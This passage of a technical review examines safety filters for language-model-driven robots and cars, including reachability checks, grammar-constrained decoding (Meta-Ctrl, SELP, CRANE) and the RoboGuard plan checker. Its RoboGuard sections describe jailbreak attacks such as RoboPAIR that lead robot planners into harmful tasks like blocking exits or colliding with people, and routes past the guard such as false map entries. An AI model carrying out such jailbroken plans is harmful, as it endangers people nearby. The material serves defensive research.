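A moving vehicle may have no equally harmless option. The car in the earlier braking example needed about 39 metres to stop from 25 metres per second. A driver approaching from behind at the same speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 37.5 metres before braking, and so needs about 77 metres in total. If the car stops in its lane just beyond a bend where drivers can see only 60 metres ahead, the next car may hit it, and stopping on a level crossing is even more dangerous.

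A vehicle therefore needs a fallback that suits its surroundings, such as slowing down in its lane until it can pull onto the hard shoulder. The earlier rule "never drive on the hard shoulder" would forbid pulling over there, so it would need an exception for emergencies. Before each manoeuvre, the software also has to confirm that a fallback will still be available afterwards.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, can express this check. It looks for the continuation whose worst moment is least dangerous. If the safety margin is at or above zero even at that moment, the machine can remain safe. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, trained a network to estimate this worst-moment margin from camera images. They used the estimate only while training robot models, to decide when a model should learn to complete its task and when it should learn to get out of danger.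 Across five environments, their models had on average 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. Because the margin is only an estimate, it does not guarantee safety. Unlike feasible-future mass, it also does not require the robot to finish its task, so a robot that stays parked in a safe place passes the test indefinitely.

### Results in six settings

Nguyen's team tested VICS-G on Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated household tasks that Zhang and colleagues created for SafeVLA. The robot has to pick up an object in front of it (PickUp), find an object in another room (ObjectNav), or find and then pick up an object (Fetch). Each violation adds 1 to the safety cost. Violations include getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle that has left the camera's view, damaging fragile items near the target, making a knife fall from the edge of a table, and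 touching a hot stove.

The six settings combine the three tasks with two versions of the model, one trained for task success and one also trained for safety. Within each setting, every method attempted the same episodes (160 for PickUp, 200 for ObjectNav and 172 for Fetch). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the mean safety cost per episode.

| Setting | Model alone | Adapted SafeDec | VICS-G |
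|---|---|---|---|
| PickUp, task training | 89.4 / 1.66 | 77.5 / 0.93 | 89.4 / 1.63 |
| PickUp, safety training | 92.5 / 0.40 | 85.0 / 0.26 | 93.1 / 0.34 |
| ObjectNav, task training | 78.0 / 7.97 | 67.5 / 0.93 | 75.5 / 3.39 |
| ObjectNav, safety training | 85.0 / 1.12 | 81.5 / 0.26 | 85.0 / 0.86 |
| Fetch, task training | 48.8 / 15.05 | 30.8 / 2.97 | 51.2 / 10.78 |
| Fetch, safety training | 57.0 / 3.47 | 36.6 / 1.74 | 55.8 / 3.01 |

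The adapted SafeDec had the lowest safety cost in every setting, 36% to 88% below that of the model alone, but its task success rate was 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points lower. VICS-G reduced the safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept the success rate within 2.5 points of the model alone. Its smallest reduction, in PickUp with task training, lowered the total cost from 265 to 260 over 160 episodes.

The adapted version of SafeDec scores actions by recent costs, failures and repetitions. It uses the same local term as VICS-G, but applies it at every step, without a gate. Unlike the original SafeDec of Kapoor and colleagues, it does not predict the robot's next state, so these results do not show how the original would perform.

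Safety training had a larger effect than VICS-G. On all three tasks, the safety-trained model on its own had higher success and lower cost than the task-trained model with VICS-G. A developer who can retrain the model should probably start with safety training. Adding VICS-G to the safety-trained models reduced the remaining cost by 13% to 24%.

### Episodes that end early

VICS-G reduced the cost most in ObjectNav with task training. The full results include VICS-S, a version with extra hand-written rules for each task.

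| Method | Tasks completed | Mean safety cost | Mean violations | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 156 of 200 | 7.97 | 5.41 | 92.2 |
| Adapted SafeDec | 135 of 200 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 71.2 |
| VICS-G | 151 of 200 | 3.39 | 2.38 | 92.3 |
| VICS-S | 154 of 200 | 4.20 | 2.84 | 91.4 |

Episodes were 23% shorter with the adapted SafeDec than with the model alone. A robot that stops early has no further chance to hit anything, so a filter can lower the safety cost by ending difficult episodes. A robot that stopped at its first step would have a perfect safety record but would never complete a task such as finding an apple.

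The cost fell by 88%, although episodes were only 23% shorter. Shorter episodes would explain only a 23% reduction if the cost built up evenly, but it can build up quickly when a robot is stuck. In one episode that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the model alone kept retrying failed forward moves near an obstacle and never reached the apple, with a cost of 23. The adapted SafeDec also failed to reach the apple, ending near the same obstacle with a cost of 3. VICS-G chose the same first 68 actions as the model alone, then replaced some of the retries with turns and backward moves, and reached the apple with a cost of 11.

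The scoring formula is a likely reason for the early endings. The adapted SafeDec lowers the score of every ordinary action after recent harm but exempts the actions that end a task. If a collision registers as 1 on five of the readings in the formula, every ordinary action loses at least 5 points. SafeDec then ends the task, if that is among the candidate actions, unless the model gives another action a probability about 150 times as high. VICS-G has the same exemption, but it can substitute an ending action only when the target is in view and usually within 1.2 metres.

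Counting only episodes in which the robot completed the task without any violation avoids rewarding early endings. In a separate run of Fetch with the safety-trained model, the model alone achieved this in 30.8% of episodes, the adapted SafeDec in 25.6% and VICS-G in 32.0%. The adapted SafeDec, which had the lowest cost, therefore did worse than no filter, and VICS-G was only two episodes out of 172 ahead of the model alone. VICS-G reduces the average harm per episode, but there is little evidence that it increases the number of episodes without harm.

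Counting only successes can be just as misleading. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined fifteen robot models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks and found safety violations in 18% to 28% of each model's episodes. An older model, OpenVLA-7B, had the lowest rate of unsafe successes, partly because it failed the task in many of its unsafe episodes. To address this problem, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) separates four combinations of success and safety and records how long the robot was exposed to risk.

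### How much comes from looking ahead

Nguyen's team isolated the contribution of z by setting its weight to zero and keeping the gate, the local score and the fallback. The normal weight produced fewer violations than zero weight in five of the six settings and a lower cost in four, but all these differences were small enough to be due to chance. In ObjectNav with task training, the normal weight lowered success by 3 points and raised the mean cost by 0.91. The large reduction in that setting therefore came from the gate and the penalties for recent failures, and z, which was meant to represent the future, probably made the result worse.

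One version, VICS-R, does look ahead, once per episode. Early in a Fetch task, it compares up to three actions by simulating four futures for each, far fewer than the hundreds the earlier calculation requires. The number of episodes completed safely rose from 48 to 52 out of 172, an increase that could be due to chance.

Feedback about the robot's actual movements also had an uncertain benefit. In another Fetch experiment, the researchers randomly changed the size of each movement, typically by about 10%, and ran VICS-G with and without feedback on how far the robot had moved. The mean cost was 3.64 with feedback and 4.03 without it, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from a reduction of 1.21 to an increase of 0.28. When the movements were exact, the cost was higher with feedback than without.

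All these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose the settings for VICS-G using about a tenth of the episodes that they later included in the results. The simulator also supplied VICS-G with information about which objects were visible, how far away the target was and whether the last action had caused harm. A physical robot would have to work these out from its own sensors. If its arm knocked a glass off a shelf behind it and no sensor registered the fall, the software would have no recent harm to penalise, and the gate would let the robot repeat the movement.

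## Allowing only valid high-level commands: Meta-Ctrl and command grammars

A named command such as change_lane(left) reaches the driving software as text, so masking tokens while the model writes the command can restrict the model to calls that the interface accepts. This mask needs only a description of the permitted text, whereas SafeDec's mask needs a prediction of the robot's motion. It can therefore be exact without a camera, a map or a dynamics model, but it does not account for where the vehicle is.

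### A grammar for one command

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings of text are valid. Suppose an invented car interface has a single command, set_speed(n), where n is a whole number of km/h from 0 to 50. Its grammar has two rules:

- A command is "set_speed(", then a number, then ")".
- A number is any single digit, or a digit from 1 to 4 followed by any digit, or 50.

Software can enforce a grammar like this with a finite automaton. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) defines an automaton as having a fixed set of states, transitions labelled with symbols, a starting state and one or more accepting states. A string is valid if its symbols lead from the starting state to an accepting one. At each step, the mask removes every symbol after which the automaton could no longer reach an accepting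 state.

| Text so far | What the mask allows next |
|---|---|
| set_speed( | any digit |
| set_speed(0 | ) |
| set_speed(1, 2, 3 or 4 | any digit, or ) |
| set_speed(5 | 0 or ) |
| set_speed(6, 7, 8 or 9 | ) |
| set_speed( and two digits | ) |

Suppose the car is on a motorway and the model would normally write set_speed(90). It writes "9", which the mask allows because 9 km/h is a permitted speed. The mask removes every further digit because 90 to 99 are all above 50 km/h. Only the closing bracket is left, so its probability becomes 1 and the command becomes set_speed(9). The interface accepts this, and the car brakes towards 9 km/h in traffic moving ten times as fast.

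Software that checked the finished command would instead have received set_speed(90) and rejected it, and the car could have kept its current speed. The mask turned a detectable error into a valid command with a different meaning. As a precaution, the system could record how much probability the mask removes at each step and discard the command if the amount is large.

The result also depends on how the model divides text into tokens. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that one token can cover several grammar symbols or only part of one. If "90" is a single token, the mask removes it before the model has written any digit, and the model might choose 50 instead. The same grammar could therefore produce 9 km/h with one model and 50 km/h with another.

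Diffusion language models need a different kind of mask because they fill in several positions at once instead of writing from left to right. If 9 and 40 are valid values but 90 is not, a separate mask for each position would still let the model write 90, because it would allow "9" as the first digit and "0" as the second. Dang and Ermon's method uses the automaton to choose the tokens for all the positions jointly. On a function-calling benchmark, it raised the accuracy of one diffusion model, Dream-7B, from 63.9% to 71.5%. Every call then had the required format, but more than a quarter were still wrong.

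### Looking ahead to the end of the command

The mask led to set_speed(9) because it checks only whether a valid ending exists, not that ending's probability under the model. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes this limitation of hard masking, which also appeared in the earlier two-door example.

The remedy, lookahead, is also the same. The software weights each token by the chance that choosing it leads to a valid command. The table shows lookahead applied to the first digit of the speed, using invented probabilities.

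| First digit | Model's probability | Chance of then writing a permitted speed | Product | Probability with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.875 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Without constraints, this model would write set_speed(9) 2% of the time. The mask alone raises that to 80%, because it permits all three digits at the first step. With lookahead, the probability is 10%, and the most likely first digit is 5.

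According to *GrammarRL*, calculating these chances exactly is generally impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the valid endings. Ctrl-G, a method from 2024, estimates them with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model that imitates the language model's output. An error in the estimate can change which valid command the model chooses, but it cannot make the model output an invalid one, because the automaton still gives zero probability to any token that cannot lead to a valid command.

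### How Meta-Ctrl separates text from actions

A household robot's plan can consist entirely of valid commands and still be impossible to carry out. PUTIN(mug, dishwasher) is well formed whether the dishwasher is open or closed, but the robot can do it only when the door is open. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends Ctrl-G to rules of this kind using two automata.

One automaton reads tokens and enforces the format, including the names of actions and objects. Whenever the model finishes a command, a parser converts the command's tokens into a single symbol, which Yidou-Weng and colleagues call a meta-token. The other automaton reads only these symbols. It tracks facts such as where the robot is, what it is holding and which containers are open, and it reaches an accepting state when the plan has achieved its goal.

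At each step, the software gives a candidate token the weight

p(token | text so far) × p(the finished plan obeys both sets of rules | text so far and token).

In one demonstration, the unconstrained model picked up a mug and tried to put it into a closed dishwasher. With Meta-Ctrl, the plan began with OPEN(dishwasher). While the door is closed, Meta-Ctrl gives zero weight to the tokens that would complete PUTIN(mug, dishwasher).

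A single automaton could enforce both sets of rules, but it would need a state for every combination of a position in the text and a condition of the room. For a typical task in VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores, Yidou-Weng's team calculated that this would take 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory. Using two automata means adding the numbers of states instead of multiplying them, which reduces the total to 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes. Building both automata takes about three seconds per task, and generation is then as fast as without constraints. Those three seconds would be a bigger problem for a car than for a kitchen robot, because the automata list the objects in the scene and a road scene keeps changing.

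### Results in simulated homes and on a tabletop

Yidou-Weng's team tested Meta-Ctrl with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 342 tasks in VirtualHome and 100 in BEHAVIOR, another household benchmark. The table gives the percentage of plans that achieved their goal, followed by the percentage that ran to completion.

| Method | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.3 / 23.6 | 10 / 16 |
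| Format mask only | 1.4 / 97.3 | 12 / 20 |
| Both automata, mask only | 81.7 / 87.5 | 33 / 85 |
| Both automata, with lookahead (Meta-Ctrl) | 90.4 / 97.7 | 34 / 89 |
| Search through the action rules, no language model | 83.8 / 93.1 | 31 / 77 |

With only a format mask, nearly every VirtualHome plan ran, but almost none achieved anything. An engineer who monitored only failed commands would have seen a large improvement. The model tended to write the shortest valid plan it could. In a related test, it had to list intermediate goals for turning on a light. It wrote only that the character was next to the light, which was already true.

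Most of Meta-Ctrl's success comes from the action rules. A simple search through those rules, with no language model, achieved 83.8% of the VirtualHome goals. On the BEHAVIOR task of listing intermediate goals, the search scored 52% and Meta-Ctrl scored 36%. The automaton also contains the goal in formal terms, taken from the benchmark's prompt. The results therefore show that the system can reach a goal that someone has already formalised, but they provide little evidence about whether it could interpret a spoken request.

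More accurate lookahead did not help much either. A version that assigned equal probability to all actions achieved 90.7% of the VirtualHome goals, slightly more than the trained version. The rules for some tasks require the action PLUGIN, which never occurred in about 100 million tokens of the model's own output, so the trained lookahead assigned a very low probability to plans that included it.

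On VirtualHome, Llama with Meta-Ctrl did better than every other model compared, including Claude Opus 4.8 at 87.9%. BEHAVIOR is harder for Meta-Ctrl because BEHAVIOR's prompts don't specify which objects can be opened, switched on or used to hold things. They contain enough information to encode only 24% of the conditions for the actions in the reference plans, compared with 82% for the VirtualHome prompts. Yidou-Weng and colleagues supplied much of the missing information from a public catalogue of objects and a few general rules. Even so, Llama with Meta-Ctrl achieved 34% of the BEHAVIOR goals, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any constraint. Constraints can prevent a small model from skipping a step, but they can't supply knowledge that is missing from both the model and the rules.

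The general rules were also too strict for some tasks and rejected 17 of the 100 reference plans for BEHAVIOR. Under one rule, for example, buckets have no lid, but some reference plans open a bucket. If the automaton finds no way to complete a task, Meta-Ctrl drops the action rules and enforces only the format. This may be acceptable in a benchmark, but, as with VICS-G's fallback, a real household robot should usually stop instead.

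The team also ran three tasks on a physical robot arm, 20 times each. All 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans were valid, compared with three of the 60 from the unconstrained model. The arm completed the task in 51 attempts with Meta-Ctrl and in two without it. Of Meta-Ctrl's nine failures, four came from errors in perceiving the objects and five from errors in carrying out the movement.

Perception errors can also undermine the guarantee itself, because the automaton's starting state comes from camera data. If the software mistakes a closed dishwasher for an open one, it will approve a plan that pushes a mug into the closed door. Yidou-Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to the robot's estimated state.

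### Rules that a user states in words

In Meta-Ctrl, engineers write the action rules for each family of tasks. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025) instead takes the rules from the user's instructions. In one example, a drone must visit the rooms on two floors, and the user adds "Don't visit the black room before the orange room". A language model translates this into temporal logic as ¬black U orange.

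The translation could be wrong, so SELP produces about 200 candidate formulas from different paraphrases of the instruction, groups those that are logically equivalent, and uses the largest group. Wu and colleagues argue that this vote makes a model that is right more than half the time very reliable. That holds if the errors are independent, but an ambiguous instruction could produce the same wrong reading in most of the candidates, and the vote would then select it.

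SELP converts the chosen formula into a Büchi automaton, a type of finite automaton that can represent rules about infinite sequences, and checks each action the planning model proposes against it. In Wu and colleagues' example, the model has written "Goto" and gives landmarks A, B and D probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.04. The user has forbidden visiting A before B, so the software sets A's probability to zero and rescales those of B and D to 0.76 and 0.16.

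The test rejects an action if no continuation could satisfy the instructions, even when the action itself breaks no rule. In the drone example, another rule is that the drone may never enter the orange room after visiting the blue room. The task requires visiting both rooms, so the mask has to block entry to the blue room until the drone has visited the orange room.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) cites a safety rate of 95.2% for SELP on drone navigation, compared with 37.6% for unconstrained GPT-4, and notes that the tests were short and simulated. A flight counts as safe if the drone finishes its task as the user instructed, so flying low over a crowd would count as safe if the user had asked for it.

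### Checking the grammar without access to the tokens

Meta-Ctrl and SELP both change the model's probabilities. But Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026), in *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, note that companies that offer models over the internet often limit control over decoding, so their customers have to guide the model with prompts or preprocessing.

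Their own system doesn't need such control, because it applies the grammar after the model has finished. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B converts an instruction such as "take the laptop" into a structured command with an action and its details. A parser replaces known synonyms with standard names, then checks the command against a list of permitted actions and the details allowed for each. If the command fails the check, the software sends the model an error message and asks again, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, the software outputs an empty command.

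Huo's team tested the system on 66 instructions from a public collection. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Method | Matched the reference exactly | Valid, but different from the reference | No valid command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 24 | 25 | 17 |
| Grammar parser alone | 14 | 33 | 19 |
| Model with grammar and retries | 32 | 18 | 16 |

Adding the grammar and retries produced eight more exact matches but only one more valid command, so they mainly corrected details. Of the 50 valid commands, 18 still differed from the reference. Some of these differences may be harmless, but seven of the 18 commands shared less than three-quarters of their content with the reference. With only 66 instructions, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

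In 16 cases the robot would have received an empty command and done nothing. For a stationary factory arm, that is better than silently changing 90 to 9, because an operator can see that the instruction failed and repeat it.

### Leaving room for reasoning

Strict grammars can also make a model's choices worse. A language model does much of its reasoning in the text it writes, and a grammar that permits only the final command prevents it from writing intermediate steps.

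Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *CRANE*. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited kind of computation before each token. If the grammar permits only a finite set of short answers, such as "yes" and "no", the model has to solve the whole problem within that limit. For example, it then can't always determine whether a network of one-way links contains a route from one point to another. This result assumes that two classes of problems are different, which most computer scientists believe. If the model may write out intermediate steps, it can in principle solve the route problem. The proof does not cover grammars with infinitely many valid outputs.

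The CRANE method applies the grammar only to part of the text. The model reasons freely until it writes an opening marker such as "<<". The mask then enforces the grammar until the closing marker, after which the model can write freely again.

Banerjee's team tested CRANE with nine models on maths problems whose answers are formulas. Accuracy was 3 to 18 percentage points higher with CRANE than with a strict grammar, and 2 to 10 points higher than with free reasoning without a grammar. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29% with either the strict grammar or free reasoning, and 38% with CRANE. It also generated about six times as many tokens with CRANE as with the strict grammar. The extra tokens take time to generate, which matters more when controlling a moving car than when solving maths problems.

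Between 88% and 100% of CRANE's formulas could be parsed, depending on the model. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains that a mask guarantees the form of any output the model completes, but doesn't guarantee that the model will complete one. With CRANE, the model might also never write the opening marker.

A robot that used this method would need a rule for which marked text counts as a command. Banerjee and colleagues note that a model may write the markers several times while still reasoning. If the software carried out every marked command immediately, the robot could act on an option that the model was about to reject.

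### Valid commands in the wrong place

Even if masking is perfect and the model has enough room to reason, the grammar for set_speed allows set_speed(50) both on an empty main road and beside a school as children are leaving. The grammar ensures that the command is well formed, but it doesn't contain the facts that determine whether 50 km/h is appropriate.

*SLoSa* (2026), which presents a small planning model for robots, distinguishes several ways a plan can fail. Output that can't be parsed, or that names an unknown action or object, is a format error. A plan is executable if the conditions for each action hold when the robot reaches that action, and safe if the resulting states also meet the safety constraints. A safe plan can still fail to reach its goal. A command grammar prevents only format errors, while Meta-Ctrl's action rules can also cover the other failures if someone encodes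 the necessary facts. In Yidou-Weng's tests, the rules mainly covered whether actions were possible and whether the plan reached its goal. One demonstration plan satisfies these rules even though it ends by turning on a stove.

A designer could add an action-level rule, for example that the car may not exceed 30 km/h in a school zone. The automaton would need to track little more than whether the car is in the zone, but it would depend on a map or a camera for that information.

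If a child steps into the road, 30 km/h may be too fast as well, because the right speed depends on the distance to the child and the car's braking. Yidou-Weng and colleagues say their automata can't express arbitrary arithmetic on continuous quantities. A designer could approximate the calculation with distance bands, such as "under 10 metres" and "10 to 20 metres", or leave it to software that measures the distance and checks the command before the car carries it out.

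## Checking a ground robot's plan before it runs: RoboGuard

A designer who can't mask a model's tokens can still check the finished plan before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a safety filter that does this for a small ground robot. SELP enforces the rules that a user states, which helps only if the user means well. RoboGuard takes its rules from the robot's designer, because the user may be trying to cause harm. That threat is realistic, because Penn Engineering reports that RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreak method, reached a 100% success rate on three robotic systems, including the type of robot that RoboGuard protects. George Pappas, who worked on both projects, says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that research on aligning chatbots has made substantial progress,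 but the same is not true for robots.

### The robot and its planner

The robot is a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research vehicle. It carries a camera that also measures depth, a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and a computer with a graphics card. Its planner is SPINE, which Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues (2024) designed for vague requests such as "Communications are down. Why?" A language model works out what the robot should look for and proposes a few function calls. The robot carries them out, mapping software records what the robot finds, and the model revises the plan. SPINE first used GPT-4, and the RoboGuard experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

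The map is a graph whose nodes are either regions, where the robot can drive, or objects, such as chairs and people. A link between two regions means the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a region means the robot can see or reach the object from that region. The planner receives the graph as text.

SPINE's model can call eight functions, five of which move the robot, extend its map or examine something. The table's last column gives invented examples of how an argument could make each one harmful.

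| Function | What it does | A harmful argument |
|---|---|---|
| goto(region) | Drives to a region on the map | The doorway of a fire exit |
| map_region(region) | Drives to a region and looks for objects | A changing room |
| explore_region(region, radius) | Explores the area around a region | A construction site |
| extend_map(coordinate) | Adds a point at the edge of the map | A point on a busy road |
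| inspect(object, question) | Examines an object to answer a question | A letter on someone's desk |

The other three functions choose which objects the camera software should detect, ask the user a question, and report an answer.

Before the robot starts, SPINE checks that the arguments in each plan are of the right type and that the map contains a path to any destination. A call to goto with the fire exit's doorway passes both checks, because the doorway is a real place that the robot can reach. As with SafeDec's forward step, the danger comes from where the command sends the robot, so banning goto would prevent the robot from doing most of its useful work.

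### From general rules to rules for one building

RoboGuard's first stage uses a second language model, which Ravichandran and colleagues call the root-of-trust model. Before the robot starts work, the designer gives this model a description of the robot, a list of its functions and some general rules in ordinary language. The first version of *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) lists three rules: "respect privacy", "do not physically harm anyone" and "stay away from hazardous areas".

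While the robot is working, the second model also receives the current map. It considers each rule in turn, writes out how the rule applies to the places and objects on the map, and then produces a formula in temporal logic. Software joins the formulas into a single specification,

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃,

where ∧ means "and". The basic statements in these formulas pair a function with something on the map. If the robot could only call goto and the map contained only regions A and B, the statements would be goto(A) and goto(B), each of which is true when the plan makes that call. On a map that shows a chemical store, the rule about hazardous areas could become G ¬goto(chemical_store).

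The second model, which writes the rules, never receives the user's request, so a prompt that misleads the planner does not reach it. It doesn't receive the proposed plan either, so it has to anticipate dangerous calls from the map alone.

A false entry in the map could get around this protection, because it would reach both the planner and the model that is supposed to restrain it. The map is built from the robot's sensor data, and SPINE's mapping software uses another model to attach written descriptions to places and objects.

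### A plan of three calls

The second stage uses no language model. Software converts φ into a Büchi automaton, the same kind that SELP uses. From the starting state, it advances the automaton by one step for each call in the proposed plan. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot receives the plan unchanged. Otherwise, the software returns a plan that satisfies φ and is meant to follow the user's request as far as φ allows.

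Suppose a user asks a robot in an office to check the fire exit and then wait in its doorway. The planner proposes three calls:

1. goto(corridor)
2. inspect(exit_door, "Is it closed?")
3. goto(exit_doorway)

The second model might express the rule against physical harm in either of these ways:

- Never enter the doorway: G ¬goto(exit_doorway)
- After entering the doorway, return to the corridor: G (goto(exit_doorway) → F goto(corridor))

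The arrow means "implies", and F means "now or at some later time". The table shows the state of each automaton as the software works through the plan.

| Call | "Never enter" | "Return afterwards" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | rule kept | no return due |
| goto(corridor) | rule kept | no return due |
| inspect(exit_door, …) | rule kept | no return due |
| goto(exit_doorway) | rule broken | return due |

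"Rule broken" and "return due" are not accepting states, so RoboGuard would reject the plan under either rule. One safe replacement would keep only the first two calls, after which the robot would wait in the corridor. Under the second rule, the software could instead add a fourth call, goto(corridor), which would bring the automaton back to "no return due". Under the first rule, no later call could repair the plan.

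Neither formula quite captures the danger. The first would stop the robot from leaving the building through that door, even at night when nobody else is there. The second has no time limit, so the automaton would accept a plan in which the robot blocks the exit for ten minutes while inspecting twenty objects from the doorway, as long as the last call is goto(corridor).

### What the theorem covers

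Ravichandran and colleagues state a theorem that the plan produced by the second stage satisfies φ, whatever the planner proposes. They add that this makes the robot safe only to the extent that φ matches the designer's understanding of safety in that setting. Safety therefore depends on the model that writes φ, which a malicious user can't address, rather than on the planner, which the user can address directly. This is an improvement, but the model can still write the wrong formula, and the automaton will then enforce it.

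The designer may also have left something out of the rules. None of the three general rules mentions property, so they give the second model no clear basis for protecting a glass display case unless the broken glass might injure someone. In other cases, the function list is too coarse. A formula about goto(corridor) can forbid the trip but can't require the robot to drive slowly, because goto has no argument for speed.

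Errors in the map have a similar effect. In one physical experiment, the researchers prompted the planner to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no person at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. When the mapping software added a person, the second model wrote a formula that forbade driving towards them, and the robot did not collide with anyone. If the software had mistaken the person for a coat stand, the formula might have allowed the robot to approach them.

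A plan can also satisfy φ while the robot's movements don't. Under the "return afterwards" rule, RoboGuard accepts a plan that ends with goto(corridor). If someone then closes a door behind the robot, that last call fails and the robot remains in the doorway. Detecting this would require a further check during execution.

Rules about the order of actions are also difficult to check because SPINE replans often and RoboGuard's published algorithm starts each check from the automaton's initial state. Suppose the robot may enter a workshop only after inspecting its warning light. If it inspects the light in one plan and tries to enter in the next, the new automaton has no record of the inspection and would reject the entry, unless the map recorded the inspection and the second model took it into account.

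### Tests on simulated maps and on the Jackal

The experiments in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* used seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a dangerous area and secretly watching someone. The researchers wrote ten versions of each, which gave 70 requests. They tried each request on maps of a laboratory, an office floor and an outdoor office park, which together cover nearly 20,000 square metres, and randomly added or removed places and objects. They ran 210 trials for each method of attack and more than 1,500 in total.

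| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request without a jailbreak, simulated | 1.25% unsafe | 0.1% unsafe |
| Simple jailbreak, simulated | 82.3% unsafe | 0.9% unsafe |
| RoboPAIR, simulated | 92.3% unsafe | 2.3% unsafe |
| RoboPAIR, physical Jackal | 100% unsafe | 0% unsafe |
| Safe tasks, simulated and physical | 100% completed | 100% completed |

The main result is that the share of unsafe plans fell from 92.3% to 2.3%, or from about 194 to about five in 210 trials. The lowest figure in the table, 0.1%, can't be an exact share of 210, since a single unsafe plan would be about 0.5%. The difference between the two columns is far too large for this to matter.

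Even with no filter, GPT-4o refused almost every harmful request that came without a jailbreak. If the researchers had tested only those requests, the unfiltered planner would have looked safe.

On the physical Jackal, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests and allowed all ten safe tasks. The researchers suggest that it did better here than in simulation because they could construct more difficult scenes in the simulator. The samples are also small. At 95% confidence, RoboGuard could still miss up to about 8% of harmful requests and block up to about 26% of safe tasks, so there is less evidence that it preserves the robot's usefulness than that it stops harmful plans.

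The researchers also tested adaptive attacks, which use feedback from the protected robot. The share of unsafe plans rose from 2.5% to 5.2% as the attacker gained more access to the system. Even an attacker who knew the map and the generated formulas failed about 19 times out of 20. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and a robot in a public building may receive requests from many people.

### Removing the written reasoning

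The second model writes out its reasoning before it produces a formula. To measure the effect of this, the researchers removed the reasoning and repeated the RoboPAIR trials on the office maps. They also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more random, from 0 to 0.5. The percentages they report correspond to these counts out of 70:

| Second model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
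|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 3 unsafe plans (4.3%) | 3 unsafe plans (4.3%) |
| Without written reasoning | 9 unsafe plans (12.8%) | 18 unsafe plans (25.7%) |

All four versions used the same automaton, so *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* attributes the additional failures to worse formulas. RoboGuard's mathematical guarantee was the same with and without reasoning, but the share of unsafe plans was six times as high in the worst version as in the best.

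The result also fits the argument for CRANE, that a model needs to be able to write intermediate steps before it answers in a strict format. The reasoning added only about 330 tokens to a total of about 4,000.

### Cost and delay

Each check needed one request to the second model and between about 3,500 and 4,300 tokens, depending on the map. Creating an adaptive attack took 15 requests and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* presents this difference as an additional burden for attackers. This advantage is weak because an attacker can reuse a prompt that works, while every plan needs a new check.

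The delay is probably a bigger drawback than the token use. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboGuard's own processing took an average of 7.59 seconds per task, nearly all of which went into writing the formulas. A Jackal can stay still for that long, but a car at 25 metres per second would travel about 190 metres, so it would need its formulas before it reached the place where they applied. For example, it might prepare the formulas for a car park while still on the approach road. The automaton check is fast enough to run immediately before the plan is carried out.

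### Results from other groups

The 92.3% figure is for a planner from 2024, and other planners may propose harmful actions more or less often. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a difference of up to 4.8-fold between language models in how often they proposed forbidden actions through ROSClaw, another system that checks actions before a robot carries them out. RoboGuard's design does not depend on the planner, but that doesn't show it will work equally well with a different planner, robot or set of tasks. Two other groups have tested it, and both found much weaker protection than the original experiments did.

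*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, Google's model for robots. In the main set of 90 scenes, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the RoboPAIR attack from 81.11% to 31.11%. Another attack succeeded in 94.44% of scenes both with and without RoboGuard. In 100 driving scenes, RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 70% to 46%, while the other attack's rate stayed at 98%.

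Across all six sets of images, Gemini without RoboGuard accepted 444 harmful requests that used the second attack, and RoboGuard blocked none of them. This follows from the identical success rates with and without RoboGuard, because Yeke and colleagues count an attack on the protected system as successful only if the unprotected model also accepted the same request. They also tested a much simpler defence, a paragraph reminding the model that it was observing the real world. Overall, this reminder worked about as well as RoboGuard.

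One reason is that RoboGuard checks function calls, and translating a request into calls can remove the dangerous detail. Yeke and colleagues found that words such as "boiling" or "violently" sometimes disappeared at this step. If the only available call is to pick up a cup, a formula can't distinguish a cup of boiling water from an empty one unless the map records the difference.

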